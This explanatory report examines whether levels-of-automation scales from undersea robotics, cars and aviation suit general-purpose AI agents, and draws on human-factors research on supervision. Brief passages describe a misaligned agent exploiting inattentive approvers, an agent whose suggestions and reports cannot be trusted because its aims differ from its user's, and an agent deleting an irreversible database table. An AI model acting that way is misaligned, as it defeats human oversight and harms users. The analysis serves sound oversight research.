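# Levels of automation applied to general-purpose AI and alignment

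## What levels of automation are and what they take for granted

A level of automation is a grade on an ordered scale that describes how a human and a machine divide a task. The scale runs from the human doing all the work to the machine doing all of it. Engineers at MIT drew up the first such scale in 1978, for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Researchers in aviation and process control adopted the idea, and the car industry now has its own scale, which US regulators use to classify automated vehicles.

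Similar scales have begun to appear for general-purpose AI, meaning AI systems that can attempt many kinds of task, including ones their makers did not specify. Much of the interest is in agents, AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or file system to carry out many steps with little or no instruction between them. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, grades them on five levels inspired by the ones for cars. Whether such levels work for general-purpose AI depends on what the older scales describe and on the conditions their designers could take for granted.

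### Ten levels for undersea work

By the 1970s undersea work was pushing divers to their limits, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs by itself. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the option in between, the teleoperator. This is a vehicle or arm, with sensors and motors, that a person controls from a distance. With a computer added, it can run by itself for short stretches while the person watches, steps in or gives it new instructions.

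Their ten levels grade how much of a decision the computer takes over. The middle column below paraphrases a wording from 2000 that Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss reproduce in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations* (2019). The right-hand column gives an invented example, choosing a car's speed.

| Level | What the computer does | Choosing a car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human decides and acts | The driver reads the road and works the pedals |
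| 2 | Offers every alternative | A display lists all the speeds the car could hold |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The display lists two or three that suit the road |
| 4 | Suggests one | The display shows 80 km/h and the driver sets it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The driver presses a button and the car goes to 80 |
| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes in time | The car goes to 80 after five seconds unless the driver cancels |
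| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The car changes speed and then displays the change |
| 8 | Informs the human only if asked | The change appears only if the driver opens a menu |
| 9 | Informs the human only if it decides to | The software selects which changes to display |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the human | The car sets its speed and the pedals do nothing |

From level 2 to level 4 the computer does more and more of the proposing, while the human still chooses and acts. At level 5 the computer carries out its proposal only if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it in time. This step is bigger than it looks. If the computer proposes a new speed and a distracted driver does nothing, the car keeps its old speed at level 5 but changes to the new one at level 6. From level 7 upwards nobody approves anything in advance, and the levels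 differ only in whether the human finds out what the computer did. The numbers only rank the levels, so the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 5 to 6.

No single level describes adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed set by the driver but slows the car behind slower traffic. Setting the cruising speed is level 1, since the driver chooses it without help. Slowing behind other traffic is something like level 7, because the car brakes without asking and the driver sees the result on the dashboard.

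### Four stages, each with its own level

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level of automation. Adaptive cruise control, for example, then has four levels instead of one. Acquisition is highly automated, but only for the distance to the vehicle ahead, which a sensor measures. The driver still has to look out for other hazards, such as a child at the kerb. Analysis is automated to about the same extent, since software works out whether the gap is closing. The choice of action is shared, with the driver setting the limits and the software choosing within them. The car then works the throttle and brakes itself. A collision warning that only beeps would score as high on acquisition and analysis, but close to zero on choosing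 an action and carrying it out.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives an aviation example, a device that helps pilots avoid other aircraft. At a low level of assessing the situation it displays all nearby traffic, and at a high level only the aircraft that poses the greatest threat. At a low level of deciding it offers options, such as climbing or turning left. At a high level it orders a climb, and may carry it out. Wickens combines stage and level into a *degree* of automation, which is how much of the human's work the machine takes over. The degree rises with a higher level, and also with a later stage. Comparing two systems is easy if one is higher at every stage, and much less easy if one does more of the analysing and the other more of the deciding. (Wickens needs the combined measure for the claim that more automation helps more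 while it works and hurts more when it fails.)

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes the single scale of ten levels as still widely influential, even after the refinement, but objects that on one scale more automation can only mean less human control. It proposes putting automation and human control on separate axes, so that a designer can aim for a lot of both.

### Six levels for cars

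SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, published its levels of driving automation in 2014 as standard J3016. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) summarises the 2021 edition, which defines the driving task as controlling the vehicle's motion, plus watching the surroundings and reacting to them. The levels differ by who does each part of this task and who responds when something goes wrong.

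| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Taking over in trouble | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver, who supervises | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | User, when the system requests it | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
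| 5 | System | System | System | Any road conditions a proficient driver could handle |

The last column refers to the operational design domain, the standard's term for the conditions a feature is designed to work in. These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day and the type of road or traffic. When a Level 4 vehicle nears the edge of its domain, or something important breaks, it has to bring itself to a safe stop. A car with only adaptive cruise control is at Level 1. If it also has sustained automatic steering, it is at Level 2, and the driver touches the controls less and must supervise all the time.

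These levels do not map onto the 1978 ones, because proposals, approvals and vetoes play almost no part in them. They are also a poor measure of skill. A Level 4 shuttle that drives only one fenced-off route may be a worse driver than a Level 2 car on a motorway. The shuttle has more autonomy (the extent to which a system acts without a person's involvement), but the car may have more capability (what a system is able to do, regardless of what its makers or users allow).

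*Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) points to a clause in the SAE standard that matters a good deal for AI. Levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and they reflect what the manufacturer intends. A Level 2 car is still a Level 2 car if its owner falls asleep at 110 km/h. An SAE level therefore records assigned autonomy, which is the autonomy somebody means a system to have, rather than exercised autonomy, which is the autonomy the system shows in use. A vehicle can also have more than one level, since different features can have different levels under different conditions.

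SAE presents all this as a vocabulary and disclaims any requirements. Canellas and Haga, writing after several fatal crashes of partly automated cars, think regulators and carmakers have used it for far more. Sheridan seems to have had a similar worry. In a 2018 comment that Canellas and Haga quote, Sheridan wrote that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and cited the US categories for cars as levels that do not suit their context. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reprints a passage from the same comment, in which Sheridan doubted that dividing work between humans and machines could ever become a science, and expected design to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". By 2018, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, had already rejected levels outright.

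Sheridan's disclaimer is slightly at odds with the 2000 paper. As Mackeprang and colleagues describe it, that paper included a procedure in which designers study how each candidate level affects human performance, weigh reliability, cost and safety, and then recommend an upper and a lower bound. Read charitably, the procedure helps designers compare levels and leaves the choice open. But it is understandable that people came to treat the scale as a design tool.

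### Five presuppositions

The scales classify systems by who does what. A separate body of research, which grew up around the scales, examines how well people do their part. Two terms from that research recur in this report. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what a system and its surroundings are doing now and will do next. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who only monitor a system notice its failures late and take over badly.

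To divide a task into levels of automation, someone must first be able to list its parts. Mackeprang and colleagues report a criticism by Sidney Dekker and David Woods that levels treat automation as substitution, in which the workflow is fixed and the machine takes over steps that a human used to perform. SAE meets the condition by defining the driving task before grading it. Undersea jobs were harder to list in advance because many of them were different each time, so this open-ended part of the work stayed with the human operator. The MIT laboratory had an arm that could take a nut off a bolt by following commands the operator keyed in: grip, turn half a circle, pull, and start again if the pull met more than a set force.

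Even a well-understood task may not fit on a single scale of automation levels. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a 2013 report on airlines that had written rigid levels into their cockpit policies. Several airlines dropped the levels after some experience with them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off as the situation requires, and the resulting combinations have no natural order.

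The assumption that the operator is known and trained is mostly an inference from the setting, since untrained people don't operate undersea manipulators. Janssen, Donker and colleagues, in *History and future of human-automation interaction*, come closest to stating it, by describing users who don't fit it. They reviewed fifty years of articles in one journal and found that research had moved from dedicated professional systems towards products for the public, whose users often have no training and only a vague idea of the system's limits. Designers also cannot predict all the settings in which people will use these products. The assumption was therefore already doubtful for cars before anyone applied levels to AI. An SAE Level 2 driver has to supervise constantly, judge when the automation is appropriate and take back the whole task at once, and Canellas and Haga argue that people cannot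 reliably do this.

The SAE standard makes explicit that the designer decides how work is divided, since the manufacturer assigns the level. A designer also sets the bounds in the 2000 procedure. The 1978 scale gives the designer less control, since an undersea operator could take the arm back at any moment by pulling on a control stick. Jamieson and Skraaning mention later schemes in which the level shifts with circumstances or the operator's condition, though someone still wrote the rules for those shifts in advance.

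The assumption that failures are recognisable is partly stated in the sources and partly inferred from them. SAE names the events that should end automated driving, which are a serious fault and reaching the edge of the domain, and a Level 3 request to take over is useless unless the system detects one of them. The research on operators seems to assume that a failure is obvious afterwards, but not that people notice it as it happens. Wickens's work is about how they often miss it. In one experiment Wickens describes, faulty guidance steered a robotic arm into a table, which was clearly a failure.

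Judging by what they leave out, these sources assume that the machine has no aims that could conflict with the operator's, though this assumption is not explicit in any of them. Even level 10, where the computer ignores the human, is an arrangement that a designer might choose rather than defiance by the machine. Wickens's examples of failure are software bugs, dead batteries and machines that behave according to a logic the operator had misunderstood. They do not include a machine that works properly towards something its operator does not want. Alignment, the field of AI research that deals with this possibility, tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

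### Which of them a general-purpose agent breaks

The assumption that tasks are listed in advance is the first to fail for general-purpose AI, more or less by definition. Someone tells an agent to sort out an expenses claim, and the agent works out the steps, which was the job left to the undersea operator. *OS-MAP* makes its five levels work by restoring a list of 416 tasks in 15 applications on Ubuntu, a desktop operating system, and uses changing the wallpaper as its example at every level. That is a sensible way to build a test, but people who use agents at work have no such list.

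The division of work between a user and a general-purpose agent is also not fixed. An agent that makes the plan also decides, in practice, how often to stop and ask, and the user can widen or narrow its permissions partway through the task. A developer can still assign the agent a level, but there is less reason to expect the autonomy it exercises to match.

Whether the operator is trained is less clear-cut, because it depends on who is using the AI. A company can train the staff who oversee its agents, and the assumption then holds about as well as it does in a control room. A member of the public is in the position of the Level 2 driver. They may also use the AI for a tax return in the morning and a computer program in the afternoon, and be expert in neither.

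How easy a failure is to recognise depends on the job. A program that will not run is as obvious a failure as a robot arm hitting a table, but a wrong figure on page 30 of a report looks like a right one. A general-purpose agent also has no operational design domain unless someone defines one, and without those limits there is no set point at which it should hand the work back.

The scales assume that the system has no aims that conflict with its user's, and losing this assumption damages the scales more than losing any other. Unlike designers of cruise control, designers of agents have to show that it holds rather than take it for granted. If an agent pursues something other than what its user intends, the suggestion at level 4, the request for approval at level 5 and the report at level 7 all come from the system the human is supposed to check.

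## For and against grading general-purpose AI by autonomy

Every developer of an AI agent has to decide when it should stop and involve a person. The case for grading agents by autonomy starts from this choice and does not depend on agents resembling cruise control. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers should make this decision deliberately, instead of letting autonomy rise whenever capability does.

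They define an agent's autonomy as how far its developer designed it to operate without involvement from its user, who can be a person or another AI system. Autonomy is separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Their example of a limited agent with a lot of autonomy is one that can only call a calculator but runs in the background all day unsupervised.

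### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues hold everything else fixed to show that design alone can change an agent's level of autonomy. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a desktop it shares with the user. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
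|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes code; the user does the planning | Accept or ignore each suggestion |
| 2, collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data | Edit the plan and the shared document, or take over the agent's work |
| 3, consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks which topics to explore further | Comment, pause the agent or request changes, but not take over |
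| 4, approver | Does the research, and asks only for things like a password or a yes to the report's format | Approve or refuse, and choose beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5, observer | Delivers a finished report with code and charts | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is easy to miss. A level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. The paper warns that a bored user could approve everything, and that a misaligned agent could take advantage of this. It suggests that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed test environments and in work so complex that human intervention would make it worse.

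They also propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that would set the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can change a database, the certificate would lapse until renewed. Other developers could consult certificates when combining agents, since a team made up entirely of level 1 agents would just wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents would be hard to steer or audit.

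To measure an agent's level of autonomy, Feng and colleagues suggest running it on a set of tasks alone, then repeating the tasks with more and more help from a user until it reaches a set success rate. The help it needed determines its level. This seems to measure both how capable the agent is and how freely it can act. An agent fails the solo round if it stops to wait for permission, but also if it carries on alone and gets the answer wrong. In the second case, it could earn a modest level because it needed help to succeed, even though nothing stops it from acting without help. For a certificate meant to cap autonomy, understating an agent's level is a worse error than overstating it.

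*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a cheaper method that scores the orchestration code, the program that runs the model, without running the agent on any tasks. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but object that it misses how the agent and user actually interact.

### Capability and permission

An earlier scheme, *Levels of AGI* (2023) by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, ties autonomy more closely to capability. It grades AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do, and higher levels of autonomy become possible as capability rises. Feng and colleagues object to earlier frameworks that link powerful models mainly to the higher levels, because a powerful model is also useful at level 1. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people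 use the company's models as agents, summarises Morris and colleagues as treating autonomy as a separate choice at deployment. That narrows the dispute to whether capability limits how much autonomy a system can have.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil propose scoring every AI application on both capability and allowed autonomy. Capability runs from C1, a model that recognises patterns when called, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5, with the human's part nicknamed "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". Reviewers score capability first, and that score caps allowed autonomy, so a C3 system cannot go above A3. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, consider a lower autonomy level. An application that is too risky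 even at A1 goes back for redesign. The framework is modelled on how companies treat employees, who need a manager's permission for many things they are able to do.

The company runs both of the paper's examples below their autonomy ceilings. One system finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It has C4 capability but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems depend on. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It has C3 capability but only gives advice (A2), because installing wrongly sized equipment down a well is irreversible. These decisions depend largely on whether a mistake can be reversed. An agent can usually undo a code commit, for example, but not a command sent to a chemical plant. Zheng and colleagues say the two deployments demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively. They report no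 failure rates, however, so the deployments better support the conclusion that a large company finds the framework usable.

The capability ceiling looks doubtful at the bottom of the scale. It keeps a C1 system at or below A1, where the system acts only when a person calls it. But a thermostat is less capable than a C1 system and runs all winter unattended, and the calculator agent is a similar case. A system needs very little capability to run autonomously if its task is narrow enough. The ceiling makes more sense for open-ended work, where an agent that cannot plan a job should not run one alone.

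Other proposals replace the single grade with a profile of each kind of agent across several dimensions. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses four: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses five, including autonomy. A profile can distinguish a chess program from an agent that handles a bank's payments, even if both act without asking anyone. Profiles are harder to turn into rules than a single grade, because two profiles may have no natural order. If autonomy remains one score within the profile, the objections to a single level of autonomy still apply to that score.

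### Objections from people who had tried levels

Those objections predate today's agents. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force reviewed many studies of levels funded by the US Department of Defense and called them "counter-productive". A mission involves many functions, often at the same time, and people and computers can divide each one differently. A drone might hold its course automatically while a person decides where to point the camera, which puts it at several levels at once, and the division might change again for landing.

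The task force also thought that levels had done practical harm. Military planners had used them as roadmaps, treating each level as a milestone. Developers then built the functions the next milestone required without asking which combination of person and machine the mission needed. The resulting designs were brittle and took extra staff to run. The task force wanted designers to set out who does what in each phase of a mission and at each rank, from vehicle operator to commander.

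The Defense Science Board believed that the military was using too little autonomy and that talk of levels fed fears of uncontrolled machines, so its criticism of levels was not a call for caution. Feng et al. and Zheng et al. want levels partly so that developers can decide to stop short of the top one. The complaint about roadmaps therefore has less force against their proposals, but the complaint about systems that perform several functions at once still fully applies.

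The airlines that dropped rigid levels had reached a similar view. According to a 2013 report by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, they rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination of features that suited the situation. The finding comes from interviews, and the report doesn't give the number of airlines, but it is useful evidence because these airlines had trained and flown with levels. Jamieson and Skraaning add a case from oil drilling. At a 2014 workshop, a software architect who had been studying levels with a technical committee asked whether anyone there found them useful, and nobody did.

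According to Jamieson and Skraaning, David Kaber defended levels of automation because they are handy and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a handy model is no use if it predicts badly, and that critics need not have a replacement ready.

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) grades automation by task instead of by aircraft. "Assistive" automation helps the pilot with a task. "Supervised" automation performs the task while the pilot watches. "Alternative" automation needs no watching while it operates, though the pilot can still do the task. With "autonomous" automation, the pilot has no means of doing the task. One aircraft can have tasks in all four categories, so nobody has to rank different combinations of automation, as the airlines had struggled to do.

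In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a design can be high on both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets the surgeon make more precise incisions. Shneiderman allows exceptions where only one is wanted. Airbags and pacemakers have to act too fast for anyone to control them, and people play the piano because they want to do it themselves. Designs that are high on both are hard to describe with the five user roles. Suppose two agents ask for approval equally often, but only one previews its changes and lets the user undo any of them. That agent gives its user more control, but counting approvals would not show the difference.

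*Coactive Design* (2014), by Matthew Johnson and colleagues, proposes analysing interdependence instead of grading autonomy. For each step of a task, the designer lists what the person and the machine can each do and where one needs or could use the other's help. The designer then makes sure that each can observe, predict and redirect the other. In the research request above, the agent needs the user's login at a paywall, and the user needs to see the agent's sources before relying on a summary. Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as "co-active partners" and wants them to support human activities. In practice the two approaches overlap a good deal, because in both, the designer considers what the person can see and change at a given step.

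### Whether somebody is always supervising

The Defense Science Board told commanders that "all systems are supervised by humans to some degree". This is probably still true of most AI agents in a loose sense, since somebody started them and could switch them off, but it is no longer safe to assume that somebody is watching them. The FAA's "autonomous" category excludes pilot supervision of the task by definition.

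Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) from businesses and developers who build on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. That figure is an upper bound on the involvement Anthropic could see, because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. People may also have checked some results later, where Anthropic could not see it. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest. How much people supervise the AI now has to be established for each deployment.

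### What experienced users do

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, its coding agent, bear on the dispute more directly. By default Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it run without asking. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so fully in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

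Experienced users grant more autonomy as measured by approvals, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic thinks they have switched from checking each action beforehand to watching and intervening. This is plausible, but they may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more input from them. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so a higher interruption rate doesn't only reflect closer supervision. The experienced users are also unusual. Everyone in this comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that regulators should not require approval of every action.

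The agent's own behaviour also affects how much autonomy it exercises. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A single session could therefore include a question about which approach to take (level 3), a user taking back part of the work (level 2) and a long run of actions that nobody approved (closer to level 5). Anthropic concludes that autonomy emerges from the model, the user and the product together. This conclusion concerns exercised autonomy, whereas Feng and colleagues define autonomy as assigned by the developer's design. The usage figures suggest how far the two can diverge as a user gains experience.

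### A session of 200 actions

A single autonomy level can hide one risky action among many routine ones. In an invented example, a programmer asks an agent to tidy up an app that stores customer records. The agent takes 200 actions. It reads 120 files, makes 60 edits, runs 19 tests and deletes one old database table that has no backup.

Suppose each action has a 2% chance of being a mistake. An ordinary mistake takes five minutes to fix, but a wrongly deleted table takes 80 hours to rebuild. The expected loss is then about 20 minutes from the 199 ordinary actions (199 × 0.02 × 5) and 96 minutes from the one deletion (0.02 × 4,800). Suppose also that the programmer takes ten seconds to review an action before approving it and catches half of all mistakes.

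| Setting | Actions without approval | Expected loss from mistakes | Time spent approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing needs approval | 200 | 116 minutes | None |
| Only the deletion needs approval | 199 | 68 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Everything except the deletion needs approval | 1 | 106 minutes | 33 minutes |

An old rule that lets the agent run maintenance scripts without asking would produce the last setting, odd as it looks. Measured by the share of unapproved actions, the first two settings allow almost the same autonomy and the third allows hardly any. Yet the second is by far the best, and the third is worse overall than having no approvals at all. One irreversible action in 200 is also plausible, since Anthropic classed 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible, which would be one or two in a session of this length.

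The five user roles separate the two settings better than a percentage would, placing the first close to level 5 and the second at level 4. But in Feng and colleagues' example of level 4, the user asks to approve any step that involves a login screen. An agent with that rule would also be at level 4, and it would delete the table without asking.

### What a level belongs to

Much of the dispute is about what the level applies to. Feng and colleagues apply it to an agent with a given model, tools and environment. Anthropic applies it to a deployment, which can look different from one session to the next, and the FAA applies it to a task. In the 200-action session, each action seems to need its own level.

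Grading only single actions can miss risk that builds up across them. Sixty edits that are each harmless could together open a security hole. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar problem when they scored the drilling-data system. Each of its component agents had C3 capability, but together they could pursue a larger goal and scored C4, so the researchers assess the whole application.

The best defense of levels is that a system's level is a ceiling on its autonomy and was never meant to describe each thing the system does. A weight limit on a bridge is useful even though most vehicles weigh far less. Buyers and regulators cannot inspect 200 actions in advance, so they need a short rating, to which they can add conditions, such as level 4 with approval for anything irreversible. This answers most of the critics' case, provided that the system does not exceed its level.

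Current coding agents are difficult to certify because users can change their level of autonomy. A Claude Code user can turn approvals off, so either the certificate would have to record the highest setting available or the developer would have to remove that setting. If certificates recorded the highest setting, many coding agents would probably get the same high level, and buyers would learn little from it. Removing the setting would make the level informative, but would take away an option that the most experienced users choose in over 40% of their sessions. Somebody would also have to decide which actions count as irreversible or consequential, and Feng and colleagues list the agent's ability to recognise such actions among the open questions for level 4.

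## Whether people who supervise AI lose attention and skill

The research on operators may apply to AI even if levels of automation do not, because its findings are about people. Someone who checks an agent's work has the same limits of memory and attention as someone who watches a chemical plant. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take this view in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They draw heavily on the older research but criticize formal accounts of the user's changing role for leaving out how much attention each role demands. An approver, for example, has to judge each request as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's whole plan.

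Findings about operators who watch dials may not apply to people who read an AI's finished report, because the jobs are different. How far they apply depends on why operators lose attention and skill.

### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how automating an industrial plant can make its operator's job harder. Designers automate the work they know how to automate, which is mostly routine. This leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong, without the practice that the routine work provided. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, but after a long time only watching, they may overshoot and have to correct, as a novice does. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often.

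Operators also lose track of the current state of the process. In plants run by hand, some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has no time for that. The emergency is probably also unusual, so it requires more skill than normal operation.

Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also get less practice as automation improves, so the most successful systems may need the most operator training. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the first generation of automated plants was "riding on" the skills of people who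 had once run them by hand, skills that later operators would not have.

Wickens divides the out-of-the-loop problem in much the same way. People fail to notice that something is wrong, or notice but don't understand it, partly because they remember less about actions they did not take themselves. They may also have lost the skill to step in. The automation's first failure is the worst because nobody expects it. In the robotic arm experiment, the guidance was right for six trials and wrong on the seventh. A model of where operators look predicted the pattern of collisions and near misses well, but people did worse than it predicted. Wickens attributes this to operators looking at the right display without paying attention to it.

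The half-hour limit matters less for someone who reviews finished work, because they can take breaks. The loss of understanding probably matters more, because the reviewer made none of the choices in the work. Bainbridge also noted that if a computer makes the decisions because it makes them better than the operator, the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. This problem closely fits AI.

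### The lumberjack effect and its critics

Wickens claimed that more automation helps people more while it works but hurts them more when it fails. This is called the routine-failure trade-off, or the lumberjack effect (taller trees fall harder). In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 studies that had varied the degree of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work in routine conditions, but they coped worse with failures and had less situation awareness. Wickens later described the effect on awareness as weak, though statistically significant.

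The 18 studies provide very little evidence about professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four had participants who were not students. By their tabulation, just one of those four, on air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no trend.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed nuclear crews carry out realistic procedures in a full power plant simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

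Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the wrong thing had failed. (DOA stands for degree of automation.) A valve in the plant did not close, but the procedure system went on working. The experiment therefore tested whether a working aid helps crews handle a broken plant, and it is no surprise if a better aid does no harm. They also objected that:

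- the study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare gains with losses
- there were only eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to detect a difference
- the awareness test asked which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

The crews' own ratings, meanwhile, did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

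The objection about the valve seems right, and it is the most important one for AI, because when an agent puts a wrong figure in a report, the aid itself has failed. But the reply adds no new evidence about professionals, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open. The student samples may be less of a weakness for AI than they look, because a student with a few hours' practice is more like the typical user of a general-purpose agent than a licensed nuclear operator is. However, the laboratory tasks were much simpler than the work people give to agents.

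### When more automation pays

Even if the trade-off is real, more automation can still be worthwhile. Let *f* be the share of cases in which the automation fails, *g* the gain from extra automation when it works, and *c* the extra loss when it fails. The average benefit per case is (1 − *f*) × *g* − *f* × *c*, which is positive only if *f* is below *g* / (*g* + *c*).

Suppose a company has an agent draft invoices for a clerk to finish, then lets the agent write and send them itself. The change saves two minutes on each correct invoice, but a wrong one takes 38 minutes longer to sort out than before because it has already reached the customer. The break-even failure rate is 2 / (2 + 38), or 5%.

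| Failure rate | Minutes saved on correct invoices, per 100 | Extra minutes lost on wrong ones | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 196 | 76 | 120 saved |
| 5% | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| 10% | 180 | 380 | 200 lost |

Reducing the extra loss raises the break-even point, to 10% if the loss is 18 minutes instead of 38. Wickens describes a similar reduction in an experiment with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. A tool recommended ways to keep aircraft apart, and after a run of good advice it directed one into the path of another. Half the participants also had a display of the aircraft's altitudes, which removed much of the loss from that first failure. But that display showed raw data, while an agent's account of its work is usually more text from the same agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such explanations can be wrong and can raise trust when they shouldn't.

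*f* is hard to know for open-ended work. A plant has a limited set of processes and a record of how often each one fails. In open-ended work, the failure rate on invoices is a poor guide to the failure rate on contracts, and either may change when the developer updates the model. Even for a single kind of task, the user needs a long record, because an agent that fails 5% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of completing 59 tasks without a failure.

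That calculation assumes that the user spots every failure. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and observed that a control system can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of hand. A language model's mistakes are hard to see because its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Users who count only the failures they notice will underestimate *f*, and may keep adding automation well past the point where it is worthwhile.

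### Reviewing an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) gives some idea of how many failures people notice. In the study, 36 people who knew Python each used a coding agent to do six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it had an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the rest, it had an error that the check missed. The instructions warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

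Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5. If an agent failed on 10% of invoices, a clerk who caught errors at this rate would notice failures on about 4%. The company would think the failure rate was below the 5% break-even point while losing 200 minutes on every 100 invoices.

In 65 of the 71 misses, people did some checking beyond the automatic check, so laziness does not explain most of them. Often people ran the wrong checks. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, people produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it.

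People seemed to pay more attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. This fits the idea that people pay less attention when automation is reliable, but the second result comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

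The study is stronger evidence that people miss an agent's errors than that supervising agents makes them miss more. Nobody in it wrote the code by hand, so we don't know how many errors the same people would have found in their own work. Results also varied widely between tasks, with participants fixing 8% of silent errors in one and 75% in another.

### Skill lost and skill never acquired

If supervisors lose their skills, the extra loss from each failure grows. In the invoice example, if that loss rose from 38 minutes to 78, the break-even rate would halve to 2.5%. The best-known evidence that AI erodes skills comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss.

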